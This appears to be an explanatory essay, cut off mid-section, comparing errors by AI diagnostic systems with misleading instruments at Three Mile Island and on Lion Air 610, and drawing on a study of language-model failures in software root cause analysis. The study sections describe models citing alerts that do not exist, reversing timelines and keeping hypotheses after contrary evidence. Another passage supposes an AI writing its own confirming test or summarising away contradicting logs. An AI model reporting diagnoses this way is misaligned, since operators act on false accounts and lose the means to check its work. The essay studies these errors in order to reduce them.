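# How AI errors in diagnosis differ from misleading instruments in aircraft and nuclear plants

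## What a misleading instrument is, and why AI diagnosis is compared with one

A misleading instrument is a sensor or display that gives a believable but false reading of a machine's state. It usually does more harm than a dead gauge, because crews act on a plausible value but look elsewhere when a dial is blank. Pilots and reactor operators are especially vulnerable because they cannot directly see the conditions they control, such as the angle at which air meets the wing or the water around the fuel.

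Diagnosis is working out from the readings what is wrong with a system and why. People then act on that judgement. AI systems now do some of this work, such as reading logs, explaining failures and assessing whether a system is safe. Sometimes they produce an AI-corrupted diagnosis, which is one that is false because the AI made an error in gathering, interpreting or reporting the evidence.

The errors discussed here are non-adversarial, meaning that the AI is not trying to deceive or evade the people who check its work. A misleading gauge is a natural comparison because it has no such aim either. In both cases, someone mistakes a false picture for the actual state of affairs and acts in a way that would have been sensible if the picture were accurate.

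### From a physical quantity to an action

A sensor on a pipe converts a physical quantity, such as the temperature of the water, into an electrical signal. A display in the control room converts the signal into a number. An operator reads the number alongside others, forms a diagnosis, such as that a valve upstream is leaking, and acts on it by closing a second valve. Any link in this chain can fail while the others work perfectly.

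An angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, failed on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that crashed thirteen minutes after takeoff in October 2018. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein quotes the investigators' report in *Your lying virtual eyes*, an essay on his blog, Surfing Complexity. The sensor was a replacement that someone had miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and the repairers did not notice. During the flight, an automatic system pushed the nose down in response to the sensor's data.

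Hochstein also describes a Learjet 60 that overran a runway in South Carolina in September 2008. During an abandoned takeoff, its underinflated tyres burst and damaged sensors in the wheel well. Because of the damaged sensors, the control logic treated reverse thrust as unsafe and switched the engines to forward thrust while the pilots' levers were still set to reverse. Four people died. In this case, the automation acted directly on the sensor data, without a human diagnosis in between.

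Even when every sensor works, a display can mislead, or someone can reach the wrong diagnosis from correct displays. Both happened at Three Mile Island. The plant also had plenty of check channels, which are any routes by which someone could notice an error, such as a second sensor, a test, a log or a reviewer.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was a pressurized water reactor. Water carried heat from the core to the steam generators at a pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), which kept it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer maintained that pressure. It normally held about 800 cubic feet of water, with 700 cubic feet of steam above it as a cushion. A relief valve on top of the tank opened when the pressure climbed too high and let steam and water out through a drain pipe. If the relief valve stuck open,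 operators could stop the flow by closing a backup valve, called the block valve.

The official account comes from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by the mathematician John Kemeny. At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators began to stop. The reactor's water then lost less heat, so it warmed and expanded. The pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the fission, though radioactive decay kept producing about 6 percent as much heat. Pressure then fell. At 13 seconds it reached 2,205 psi, where the relief valve should have closed, but the valve stayed open.

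A light on the control room panel led the operators to believe that the valve had shut. The light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, meaning that the system had sent the signal to close. It did not measure the valve's actual position.

On 29 March 1978, during tests at zero power, an electrical fault made the same relief valve fail open. The operators did not realise it because the control room had no indication of the valve's position, according to *Safety Injection Occurs at TMI-2*, a record of the event from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. The valve closed when electrical power returned after four minutes. One of the two corrective actions was to add a position indication to the control room, so the light that misled the crew a year later seems to have been added to fix this problem. The light cannot fully explain the later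 crew's mistake, though, since the 1978 crew also missed an open valve when there was no light.

The second false picture came from a working gauge, the one that showed the water level in the pressurizer. No instrument showed whether water covered the core. As the NRC explains in its background account of the accident, the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so there seemed to be no need for one. The operators instead judged the amount of water from the pressurizer level, a method that is normally sound but badly wrong when there is a hole at the top of the pressurizer. Pressure dropped, and about five and a half minutes into the accident the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the system was losing water.

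The crew's training made the misreading worse, because it had taught them to keep the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, which would make the pressure harder to control and might damage the plant. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps had started automatically and were injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute. Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, saw the water level rising and concluded that the pumps were injecting too much. About two and a half minutes after they came on, he shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then began draining water out of the system. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that full injection would have prevented damage to the core even with the relief valve stuck open.

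Other readings pointed to the leak, and there were a good many of them.

| When | Reading | What it pointed to | What the crew did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Pressure falling while the water temperature held constant | Loss of coolant | Went by the pressurizer level |
| First two hours | Drain pipe far hotter than normal, up to 285°F | Steam passing through an open relief valve | Put it down to residual heat |
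| 4:11 a.m. | Alarm for high water in the sump of the containment building | A leak or break | Stopped the sump pumps at about 4:39, with the source of the water still unknown |
| 4:20 a.m. | Neutron count in the core above normal | Steam bubbles displacing water | Did not recognise it |
| Around 4:20 a.m. | Temperature and pressure rising in the containment building | Steam escaping into the building | Turned on cooling and fans |
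| Shortly after 5:00 a.m. | All four reactor coolant pumps vibrating severely | Pumps moving steam as well as water | Shut the pumps down to protect them |

The drain-pipe temperature is the most instructive of these, because the reading was true and the crew had both the reading and written procedures for interpreting it. One emergency procedure treated 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve. Another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. But the relief valve or one next to it had been leaking slightly, so the pipe normally ran hot. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, later found about 198°F in the logs and remembered readings just over 200°F. The operators had stopped treating the threshold as a warning. When the temperature rose further, Zewe reasoned that the relief valve had opened briefly and that the pipe needed time to cool. He recalled a reading of about 230°F,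 but the recorded data reach 285°F. His explanation was reasonable if the light was right, but the light was wrong and led him to discount a true reading.

The control room's design made the operators' work harder. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the trivial ones. The other operator, Craig Faust, told the inquiry, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and the printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events. Two lights correctly showed that valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Faust found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it diverted attention from the real problem.

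The leak lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, over a third of what the system held. Shortly after 6:00 a.m., Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, asked on a conference call whether anyone had shut the block valve. The operators shut it at 6:22, but it is unclear whether his question prompted them to. Frederick testified at one point that a supervisor from the incoming shift suggested shutting it, and at another that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If the second account is right, the operators stopped the leak without first diagnosing it correctly.

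A correct diagnosis did not follow right away either. The crew did not restart the high-pressure injection for almost another hour, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot core was above the water. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods.

The inquiry did not fully agree on where the failure occurred. Its findings criticise instruments that went off-scale and so deprived the operators of important diagnostic information. Thomas Pigford, a commissioner and professor of nuclear engineering, wrote in a supplemental view that the plant's instruments had enough range for diagnosis. He blamed how little of that range the displays showed, how they showed it, and the operators' misreading. He added that the procedures, which the industry changed after the accident, gave no step-by-step path from the readings to the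 problem. On either account, the physical sensors were largely not at fault, and the failures came later, in the display and the diagnosis.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, had already made the same mistake in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open. The pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because of the rising level. The consequences were minor because the plant was running at only 9 percent power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote a memorandum urging his employer to send operators clear instructions, but the company sent no new instructions.

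### An AI system in the same chain

In a plant or a large software service, an AI system may have access to the telemetry, the stream of readings that the sensors send. When someone asks what is wrong, the system queries the telemetry, selects the readings that look relevant, writes an explanation, and may recommend an action or carry it out. A gauge only displays a reading, while this system also diagnoses the problem and sometimes acts on it.

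Suppose the Three Mile Island crew had been able to ask an AI diagnostic system at 4:30 a.m. why the pressure was so low. The system might have made an error in gathering evidence, by finding the close signal in the record of valve commands and never fetching the drain-pipe temperature. It might have made an error in interpretation, by fetching the temperature but attributing it to residual heat, as Zewe did. Or it might have gathered and interpreted the evidence correctly but made an error in reporting, by writing in its summary that the pipe temperature was normal. All three errors would look the same to the operator, who would read a clear paragraph stating that the relief valve was shut, perhaps with advice to cut back the injection.

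The illustration also shows a limit of the comparison. An AI system that explains away a hot pipe is repeating the mistake of Zewe, who had a theory of the accident, rather than failing as the valve light did. Judged by how the error arises, AI diagnosis looks at least as much like a misguided colleague as like a bad gauge. The comparison with an instrument still fits the position of the person who receives the output. That person cannot see the machine, asked the system because reading everything directly would take too long, and gets back a picture to act on. All of this is inferred from how the links in the chain fit together, and no accident inquiry has established it as Kemeny's established the facts about the valve light.

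We can infer that an omission in a written diagnosis is harder to catch than a misleading light. The light at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not affect the other readings, and anyone who walked around the panel could have found the drain-pipe temperature. A written diagnosis inevitably leaves things out. The raw telemetry still exists, but a reader will check it only if they suspect something is missing.

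### Who draws on the instrument precedent

The precedent already appears in writing about AI, in a narrower form. *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, an undated collection of AI failures from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, has an entry on faulty sensors. The entry's examples include the 737 MAX crashes and early smart thermostats whose batteries died and left houses freezing. MITRE advises developers to learn from the long history of research on sensor failure in cars, power production, manufacturing and aviation. It notes that in aviation this research led to certification rules such as triple redundancy (three components for one job) for any part necessary for flight.

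The advice is sensible, but it concerns AI that relies on a faulty sensor. In an AI-corrupted diagnosis, the sensors may be fine and the AI's output is the bad reading. Applying lessons from the first case to the second needs separate justification.

Hochstein's essay gets closer. It starts from safety researcher Richard Cook's point that people who operate software never see or touch the system itself. They see representations on screens and infer everything they believe about the system from those. Cook calls this boundary the line of representation. Hochstein cites the Three Mile Island light as a representation that didn't match what it represented. He adds that automated components have the same limitation as people, since they too receive only signals from other components. He thinks people still cope with bad sensors better than automation does, and he wishes designers would put more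 effort into helping people make sense of conflicting signals.

Surfing Complexity is about control systems, not AI that explains failures, but its argument extends easily to such AI. An AI system that summarises telemetry adds a second representation on top of the telemetry, and the operator's inferences then depend on both. Software operators also lack the kind of physical evidence that the 1979 reactor crew had, such as a hot pipe and a wet floor. Most of the evidence in a software service consists of logs and metrics, which are themselves representations.

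### The claimed differences

Several claims about how physical instruments and AI systems differ count against the comparison. Each is plausible but needs testing, and some already look less clear-cut given the record of Three Mile Island.

Physical faults are supposed to be limited in kind and size. A valve light is on or off and a thermometer gives one number, so engineers can write a fault model, which lists the ways they expect a component to fail, usually with a size and a probability for each. An AI system can be wrong about anything it can write about. But the valve light's limited fault still led to a much wider misdiagnosis, because the crew built a whole false account of the plant around it.

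Some also argue that AI errors differ from physical faults because they can adapt and come in fluent prose. A broken light shows the same thing no matter who looks at it or what they ask. An AI system asked about the hot pipe can give a new, persuasive reason to ignore it, so questioning the error may reinforce it. In 1979, the people in the control room came up with their own reasons to ignore the pipe.

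The claim about checking is that an instrument's reading can be compared with physical fact. Somebody can measure the pipe again, or go and see whether there is water on the floor. A diagnosis often names a cause, which can't be measured directly as a temperature can. This may well be the most important difference, but people don't always check what they could. At Three Mile Island the physical facts were available from the first minutes, and the leak still ran for over two hours.

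An AI system's error can also affect the evidence used to check it. The valve light influenced how the crew interpreted the drain-pipe thermometer, but not the temperature it showed. An AI system that misdiagnoses a failure may itself write the test meant to confirm the diagnosis, or summarise the log that would have contradicted it.

Last, an AI error may be common to every copy of the same model, whereas a worn valve affects only the plant it is in. But different operators at different plants can make the same wrong diagnosis. Operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, eighteen months apart, cut back the emergency water because they saw the water level rising.

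## How far a sensor reading or an AI diagnosis can be wrong

Sensors of one design tend to fail in the same few ways, and each way leaves a recognisable pattern in the readings. A written diagnosis can be false in far more ways. This difference protects people less than it seems to, because someone still has to work out what a false reading means.

### The sensor fault model

The usual fault model for a sensor covers six faults. In the table, x is the true value, y is the reading, and the sensor is a thermometer in water at 100°C.

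| Fault | Rule | What the thermometer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | y = x + b | 105°C, and always 5 degrees too high |
| Drift | y = x + kt | 101°C after a month, 102°C after two |
| Stuck value | y = c | 100°C, even after the water cools |
| Scale error | y = (1 + s)x | 105°C now, but only 52.5°C when the water is at 50°C |
| Noise | y = x + random error | Values scattered between 95°C and 105°C |
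| Dropout | no y | A blank or an error flag |

A stuck value is harder to notice than a dropout because it was correct when it stuck and stays correct until the measured quantity changes. The short list covers many sensor failures, but real sensors also fail in combinations and in ways that nobody listed. Hochstein writes on Surfing Complexity that he doubts anyone can build automation to handle every kind of sensor problem.

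The standard way to catch these faults is the residual test. A computer predicts what the sensor should show, subtracts the prediction from the measurement, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large:

residual = measured value − predicted value; alarm if |residual| > threshold

The prediction can come from a second sensor or from a model of the machine. Suppose a pump adds 10 litres of water a minute to a tank. After five minutes, the level gauge should read 50 litres higher. If it reads only 20 litres higher, the residual is −30 litres, and either the gauge is wrong or water is escaping.

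A lower threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms. If a healthy sensor has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, a threshold of 3σ gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, or about every six minutes at one reading a second. Designers therefore often require the difference to last for some time before it triggers a warning. The Boeing 737 MAX compares the captain's instruments with the first officer's, and a warning appears if the two airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots, or the two altitudes by more than 200 feet, for more than 5 seconds.

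A residual test cannot show which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong, and it misses any fault smaller than the threshold. But if the prediction is sound, a lasting error that never triggers the alarm cannot be much larger than the threshold, so the designer knows roughly how wrong an unflagged reading can be.

### Satellite navigation's version of the guarantee

In satellite navigation, this guarantee is a formal requirement. A receiver can't measure its own position error, because that would require its true position. But it can calculate a distance that the error should almost never exceed, called the protection level. Designers also set an alert limit, the largest uncertainty they will accept for a given operation, such as a runway approach.

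The European Space Agency describes both as circles around the aircraft in ESA's *Aircraft integrity* (2020). The protection level takes in all the places where the aircraft might permissibly be. The alert limit is a wider circle around it, and an alarm goes off if the uncertainty grows to reach it. The requirement, called an integrity requirement, is then:

P(error > protection level, with no alert in the time allowed) ≤ a set limit

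Some versions compare the error with the alert limit instead. Either way, the event to avoid is called hazardously misleading information, which is close to what a misleading instrument gives its crew.

Errors may exceed the tolerance undetected only very rarely. *What is Integrity Risk?*, a glossary entry from Swift Navigation, which sells positioning technology, gives an example limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours, for cars that need to know which lane they are in. Designers divide this allowance among the parts of the system and must show by analysis and testing that the total stays within it.

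This is a much stricter demand than accuracy. If a receiver's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, about 95 percent of them are under 2.9 metres, the sort of figure an advertisement would quote. But a bound that only one error in ten million exceeds has to be 8 metres, or 5.33 standard deviations. Real errors don't reliably follow the normal curve that far out. The textbook chapter *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)* explains that designers therefore need separate bounds for rare errors in normal operation and for errors when something has failed.

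ESA also distinguishes accuracy from integrity, which matters for AI. Accuracy describes a system as a whole, while integrity is a criterion for deciding whether to use it at a given moment. The mechanism that provides integrity is commonly independent of the parts it monitors. The drawback is that users of a more cautious system get more notices that it is unavailable.

### A false airspeed that follows a law

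A blocked airspeed probe can give readings that are badly wrong but still follow a clear pattern. This example is calculated from textbook formulas and does not describe a particular flight.

An airspeed probe is a tube that faces the oncoming air. The pressure inside it is the static pressure of the surrounding air plus a dynamic pressure from the aircraft's motion. The indicator subtracts the static pressure, which it gets from a separate port, and converts the remainder into a speed:

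V = √(2 × (probe pressure − static pressure) / ρ)

Here ρ is the density of air at sea level, 1.225 kg/m³. The formula ignores the compression of the air, which matters little at low speeds.

Suppose an aircraft is flying at 150 knots (77.2 metres per second) just above sea level when ice blocks both the inlet and the drain hole of its pitot probe. The dynamic pressure at that speed is 3,647 pascals and the static pressure in a standard atmosphere is 101,325 pascals, so the probe traps air at 104,972 pascals. When the aircraft climbs 1,000 feet, the static pressure outside falls to 97,717 pascals, but the pressure in the probe stays the same. The difference is now 7,255 pascals, so the airspeed indicator shows about 212 knots.

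The reading is wrong by 62 knots if the aircraft is still flying at 150. But the error follows a law:

V(shown)² = V(at blockage)² + 2 × (fall in static pressure) / ρ

At 2,000 feet the airspeed indicator will show about 258 knots, whatever the real speed is. In level flight it will not move when the pilot adds or removes power, and in a descent it will fall. A pilot or computer that suspects the fault can predict the next false reading and identify the fault if the indicator shows that reading.

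If the inlet is blocked but the drain is open, the trapped air escapes and the reading falls towards zero instead. Hochstein describes a similar failure on Air France 447, which crashed in June 2009 after ice crystals apparently blocked its probes and all three airspeed readings dropped to impossibly low values.

A pilot who doesn't suspect the fault is in danger, even though the error follows a simple law. When the indicated speed rises, the pilot's natural response is to raise the nose. The aircraft then climbs, which raises the false reading further while the real speed drops towards a stall.

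### What goes wrong in an AI diagnosis

The closest thing to a list of AI faults comes from research on root cause analysis, the search for the original fault behind an observed failure. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this for cloud software, where a fault in one component often produces symptoms several components away.

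The study used records from two test applications in which other researchers had deliberately caused faults, so the actual causes were known. MicroSS supplied 152 faults of five types, such as a missing file or high memory use. Online Boutique, a demonstration shop, supplied 148 faults of fifteen types.

Ordinary statistical tests had already turned the raw telemetry into alerts, so the models did not have to detect that something was wrong. For metrics such as memory use, this was a residual test with a threshold of three standard deviations. Each model received the alerts and a map of the system's components, either written out in full or available through lookup tools. It had to return three hypotheses ranked by likelihood, each with a faulty component, a fault type, a path by which the fault had spread, and a written justification.

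Riddell and colleagues did 48,000 runs in all with six open models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to the 104-billion-parameter Command R+. The others were two sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Every model answered in a single pass. All but DeepSeek-R1 also worked in two other ways, either alternating between reasoning and looking things up or writing a plan and working through it.

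The larger Qwen 3 did best on both applications, but it was usually wrong. The table shows the best result for each application. A hypothesis counted as correct only if it had both the right component and the right fault type.

| Application | First hypothesis correct | Any of three correct | Random guessing (first / any of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS | 31% | 36% | 2% / 6% |
| Online Boutique | 3.5% | 8.8% | 0.1% / 0.4% |

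Llama 3.2, the smallest model, did worse than guessing when it had to plan. At least one of its three hypotheses was correct in only 1 percent of MicroSS cases, largely because most of its planned runs ended in execution errors.

The kinds of mistake these models made are more informative than the rates, which should not be applied to the strongest systems now in use. Riddell and colleagues chose six models from 2024 and 2025 because a company could run them on its own machines, and they warn that proprietary models may behave differently.

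The researchers reviewed 170 outputs to build a catalogue of 16 kinds of reasoning failure. They then used GPT-5, which was not one of the models under test, to label 3,073 records of the models' reasoning. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the labelled records and reported an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.92 out of 1, which is high, though the sample is small. Records contained an average of 4.6 to 5.1 kinds of failure, depending on the way of working.

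The instructions to GPT-5 include examples of each failure. In one, a model cites a rise in a database's disk activity when no such alert exists. In another, a model treats falling memory use as evidence of high memory use. A model may also attribute a fault to a component that only logged an error from elsewhere, or attribute a problem that began at 12:15 to a data save that began at 12:20. Other failures affect the whole search. A model may pursue only its first hypothesis, or keep a claim after a tool has returned evidence against it.

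Both of those search failures were associated with fewer correct answers, as were choosing evidence arbitrarily and repeating the same reasoning without progress. When any of these four was present, the chance of a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points lower, and at least 45 percent lower in relative terms.

Accuracy often improved when the researchers withheld the traces, which record calls between services. The share of fully correct hypotheses rose by up to about 7 percentage points. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on them at the expense of other relationships in the system. A well-designed sensor system gives a noisy sensor less weight, so adding one should not make the estimate worse.

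### Why there is no threshold for an invented cause

The catalogue of 16 failures looks like the beginning of a fault model, since it names the kinds of error and the study estimates how common each one is, but it doesn't give the size of each error. GPT-5 scored the severity of failures from 1 to 5, but for most failures that concern individual hypotheses, the score depends on how many hypotheses are affected. A fabricated alert, for example, scores higher if it appears in all three hypotheses than if it appears in one. The score doesn't measure how far the diagnosis is from the truth, and it's hard to see how it could.

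The residual test depends on subtraction. An airspeed of 212 knots minus a predicted 150 is 62 knots, and an engineer can decide whether 62 knots is too much. But an engineer can't subtract "the database has run out of memory" from "the login service lacks a permission". Scoring each diagnosis 0 for right and 1 for wrong does give an error rate, which is 69 percent for the best model's first hypothesis on MicroSS. That rate describes the system as a whole, so in ESA's terms it measures accuracy and not integrity. An operator can't use it to tell whether the diagnosis on the screen is one of the 31 percent that are right.

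A program can run simple tests on some parts of a diagnosis, such as whether a cited alert exists, how two timestamps compare, or whether a claimed path follows real connections between components. Riddell and colleagues recommend such filters, but their results show that passing one can be weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct. On Online Boutique, when Llama 3.3 alternated between reasoning and lookups, it gave at least one path that existed in the system map in 73 percent of cases, but it gave a correct component and fault type in only 1.7 percent.

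An omitted hypothesis is harder still, because the output contains nothing to test. The problem also gets into any confidence figure. Suppose a system weighs three possible causes that it considers equally likely at the start, while the true cause is a fourth that it never thought of. The evidence would appear once in 1,000 cases under the first cause and once in 10,000 under each of the others. Bayes' rule then gives the first cause a probability of:

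0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) = 83%

All three causes explain the evidence badly, but one explains it less badly than the others and so looks nearly certain. More evidence won't bring in the fourth cause, because leaving it out gives it a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. A designer could set an alarm for evidence that no listed cause explains well, which would be a kind of residual test. But that test needs a reliable estimate of how often each cause produces each pattern of evidence, and a language model's written justification doesn't provide one.

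### Lion Air 610: a simple fault and a crash

Sensors are less safe than this comparison suggests, as the record of Lion Air Flight 610 shows. Indonesia's accident investigators, in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from the takeoff roll until the recording ended. In the terms of the fault model, this was a constant bias, which is about as simple as a sensor fault can be.

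The sensor was on the aircraft because of an earlier, more obvious fault. On previous flights, the captain's display had flagged the speed and altitude readings as unavailable, which is a dropout. An engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on 28 October 2018, the day before the crash, and the flags went away. The repair shop that had miscalibrated the replacement used test equipment with a switch for relative or absolute measurement. There were no written instructions for using the switch, and the wrong setting could put the same error into both of the sensor's outputs. The engineer in Denpasar said the sensor passed its installation test, but he had not recorded the values. Investigators later tried the test on a deliberately misaligned sensor, and the sensor failed, as it should have.

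On this aircraft, one biased sensor set off several problems:

- The captain's control column began to shake at liftoff, a warning of an imminent stall, and continued for most of the flight.
- The computers use the angle of attack to calculate speed and altitude, so the two pilots' displays disagreed. Just after takeoff they showed 164 and 173 knots, and later 340 and 570 feet.
- Once the flaps were up, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) began pushing the nose down. It took its angle of attack from the left sensor alone.

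The pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, which adjust the tail to bring the nose up or down. But MCAS would act again five seconds after they released the switches if the angle still appeared too high, and it did because the bias was constant.

The crew diagnosed the wrong problem, or at least a less urgent one. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which was reasonable because the airspeeds really were unreliable. The first officer had difficulty finding the checklist, then read through it while MCAS kept activating. The crew needed the checklist for a runaway stabilizer, which included cutting power to the motor that was moving the tail. The captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming the nose back up after each activation. After he handed over control, the first officer trimmed for shorter periods, and the nose-down trim built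 up until the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force and could no longer hold altitude.

On the previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the same aircraft had the same sensor with the same 21-degree bias. That crew also struggled, but after about 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations they switched off the stabilizer motor, and they landed safely. Since the sensor error was the same size on both flights, the outcome depended largely on whether the crew worked out how to respond.

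The captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, but he didn't mention that the control column had been shaking or that the crew had needed to switch off the stabilizer motor, which was the most useful evidence. The duty manager took the problem for an everyday fault.

KNKT's account shows the same weakness in the certification. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "Major", assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds and trim the aircraft properly. That rating permits a failure probability of up to one in 100,000, while the next category, "Hazardous", permits only one in ten million. KNKT estimated that the sensors had failed about once in a million hours, but the evidence was thin because it came from a single failure in a young fleet. On that estimate, the sensor met the Major limit by a factor of ten and missed the Hazardous limit by the same factor.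 Whether it was reliable enough therefore depended on Boeing's incorrect prediction of what a crew would conclude.

Boeing's engineers also left a false angle-of-attack reading out of their simulator tests of the hazard, so the test pilots never faced the alarms that would accompany it. The tests moved the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, although the final design allowed 2.5. The engineers discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, but two uncorrected activations at the 2.5-degree limit were enough to push the stabilizer to its nose-down stop.

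So the limit on the sensor's error did not limit the error in the diagnosis that followed. Anyone who argues that instruments are safer than AI because instrument faults are limited has to account for both this case and the valve light at Three Mile Island.

The 737 MAX was supposed to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message when its two angle-of-attack readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 continuous seconds. On the Lion Air aircraft they differed by 21 degrees, but the message did not appear. The software had mistakenly tied it to an optional display that only about 20 percent of airlines had bought, and Lion Air was not among them. Boeing had discovered the mistake in 2017 and decided that the fix could wait for a software update planned for 2020.

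The message might not have saved the flight. Boeing regarded it as supplementary information, and its procedure for the message gave pilots nothing to do. KNKT still concluded that the lack of the message made the fault harder for the crew and maintenance staff to diagnose. It seems that MCAS could have stopped its false activations by comparing the two sensors itself, without the crew having to understand them. No similar comparison would have caught the crew's choice of checklist, or would catch the same choice by an AI system.

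### Restricting the AI to a list of causes

A designer could restrict the AI as well, by giving it a fixed list of causes and having the software reject any other answer. The AI then couldn't report a made-up cause, and the number of possible errors would be finite.

Riddell and colleagues' instructions limited the answers to named fault types and kinds of component. On MicroSS, the 2 percent success rate for a random first guess implies about 50 possible answers. The best model's first answer was still wrong 69 percent of the time. Restricting the answers limits what a wrong answer can be, but it doesn't make one less likely, and a permitted answer can still send engineers to the wrong part of the system.

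The list does have practical advantages. With 50 possible answers, engineers can run many known faults and count how often the system mistakes each cause for each of the others. They can estimate how much harm each mistake would do and attach a permitted action to each answer. If the only permitted actions are to restart a service or return to an earlier version, a wrong diagnosis can't lead the system to delete a database.

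A designer who limits a system to a list of causes gives up the ability to diagnose any other. A system that must choose from the list will assign a new fault to whichever cause looks closest, just as the three-cause calculation made a poor explanation look almost certain. New faults are also where operators most need help, since they already have procedures for the familiar ones.

Aviation has long used fixed lists in the form of cockpit checklist handbooks. On Lion Air 610, the handbook contained the right procedure, under "Runaway Stabilizer". But KNKT points out that a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, stopped when the pilots trimmed, and then started again. The entry therefore didn't match what the crew saw. Their manuals didn't describe MCAS either, because Boeing had proposed leaving it out and the US regulator had agreed. The people who wrote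 the list did not expect this failure, and the crew went to the entry that matched the most visible symptom.

A "none of these" option helps, and a designer who uses a list should probably include one, but it brings back the trade-off from satellite navigation. A system that chooses the option readily will often give no diagnosis when operators want one, while a system that rarely chooses it will force unfamiliar faults into familiar categories. A satellite receiver can use a calculated protection level to decide, but a diagnostic system has to rely on some measure of its own confidence. Designers need to test that measure on faults they deliberately left off the list.

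A list also gets long quickly if it allows for more than one fault at a time. Fifty causes make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Few teams could test all of those, so most combinations would go untested. Riddell and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the models only single faults, and they acknowledge that real faults can overlap.

Requiring a fixed number of hypotheses can itself produce weak answers. The study required three every time, and the researchers noticed that models often gave a second or third when they seemed to have support for only one or two. Operators who see three ranked causes may reasonably assume that the system had support for all three.

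Finally, a fixed list usually restricts only the label. In the study, the models chose a fault type from the list and then explained the choice in their own words, and the fabricated alerts and reversed timelines appeared in those explanations. A designer could remove the explanation, but operators would then have only the label and less basis for questioning it. If the explanation stays, a well-written one may persuade operators of a cause that the evidence doesn't support.

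## Why wrong AI diagnoses can survive review

An AI system gives reasons for its diagnosis, whereas a gauge shows only a reading. Reviewers can sometimes find a mistake by checking those reasons, but they can also accept a wrong diagnosis because the reasons are plausible. Training may make this worse over time, because developers correct the errors that reviewers notice, and those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

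### Automation bias

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. People make an error of commission when they follow the system's wrong directions, and an error of omission when they fail to act because it did not alert them.

One example is a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong, the people relying on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing. The system wasn't AI, and it produced figures rather than arguments.

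Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The clearest experiment in the review, by Dratsch and colleagues, also involved very little argument. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram appeared beside a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

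| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the AI gave them the wrong category on a short scale. Such a category is closer to a gauge reading than to a written diagnosis, so AI can mislead people without persuasive text. According to the review, fluent language could plausibly make the problem worse, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

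### Trials with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output, and all could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to the trial summary in NEJM Clinician.

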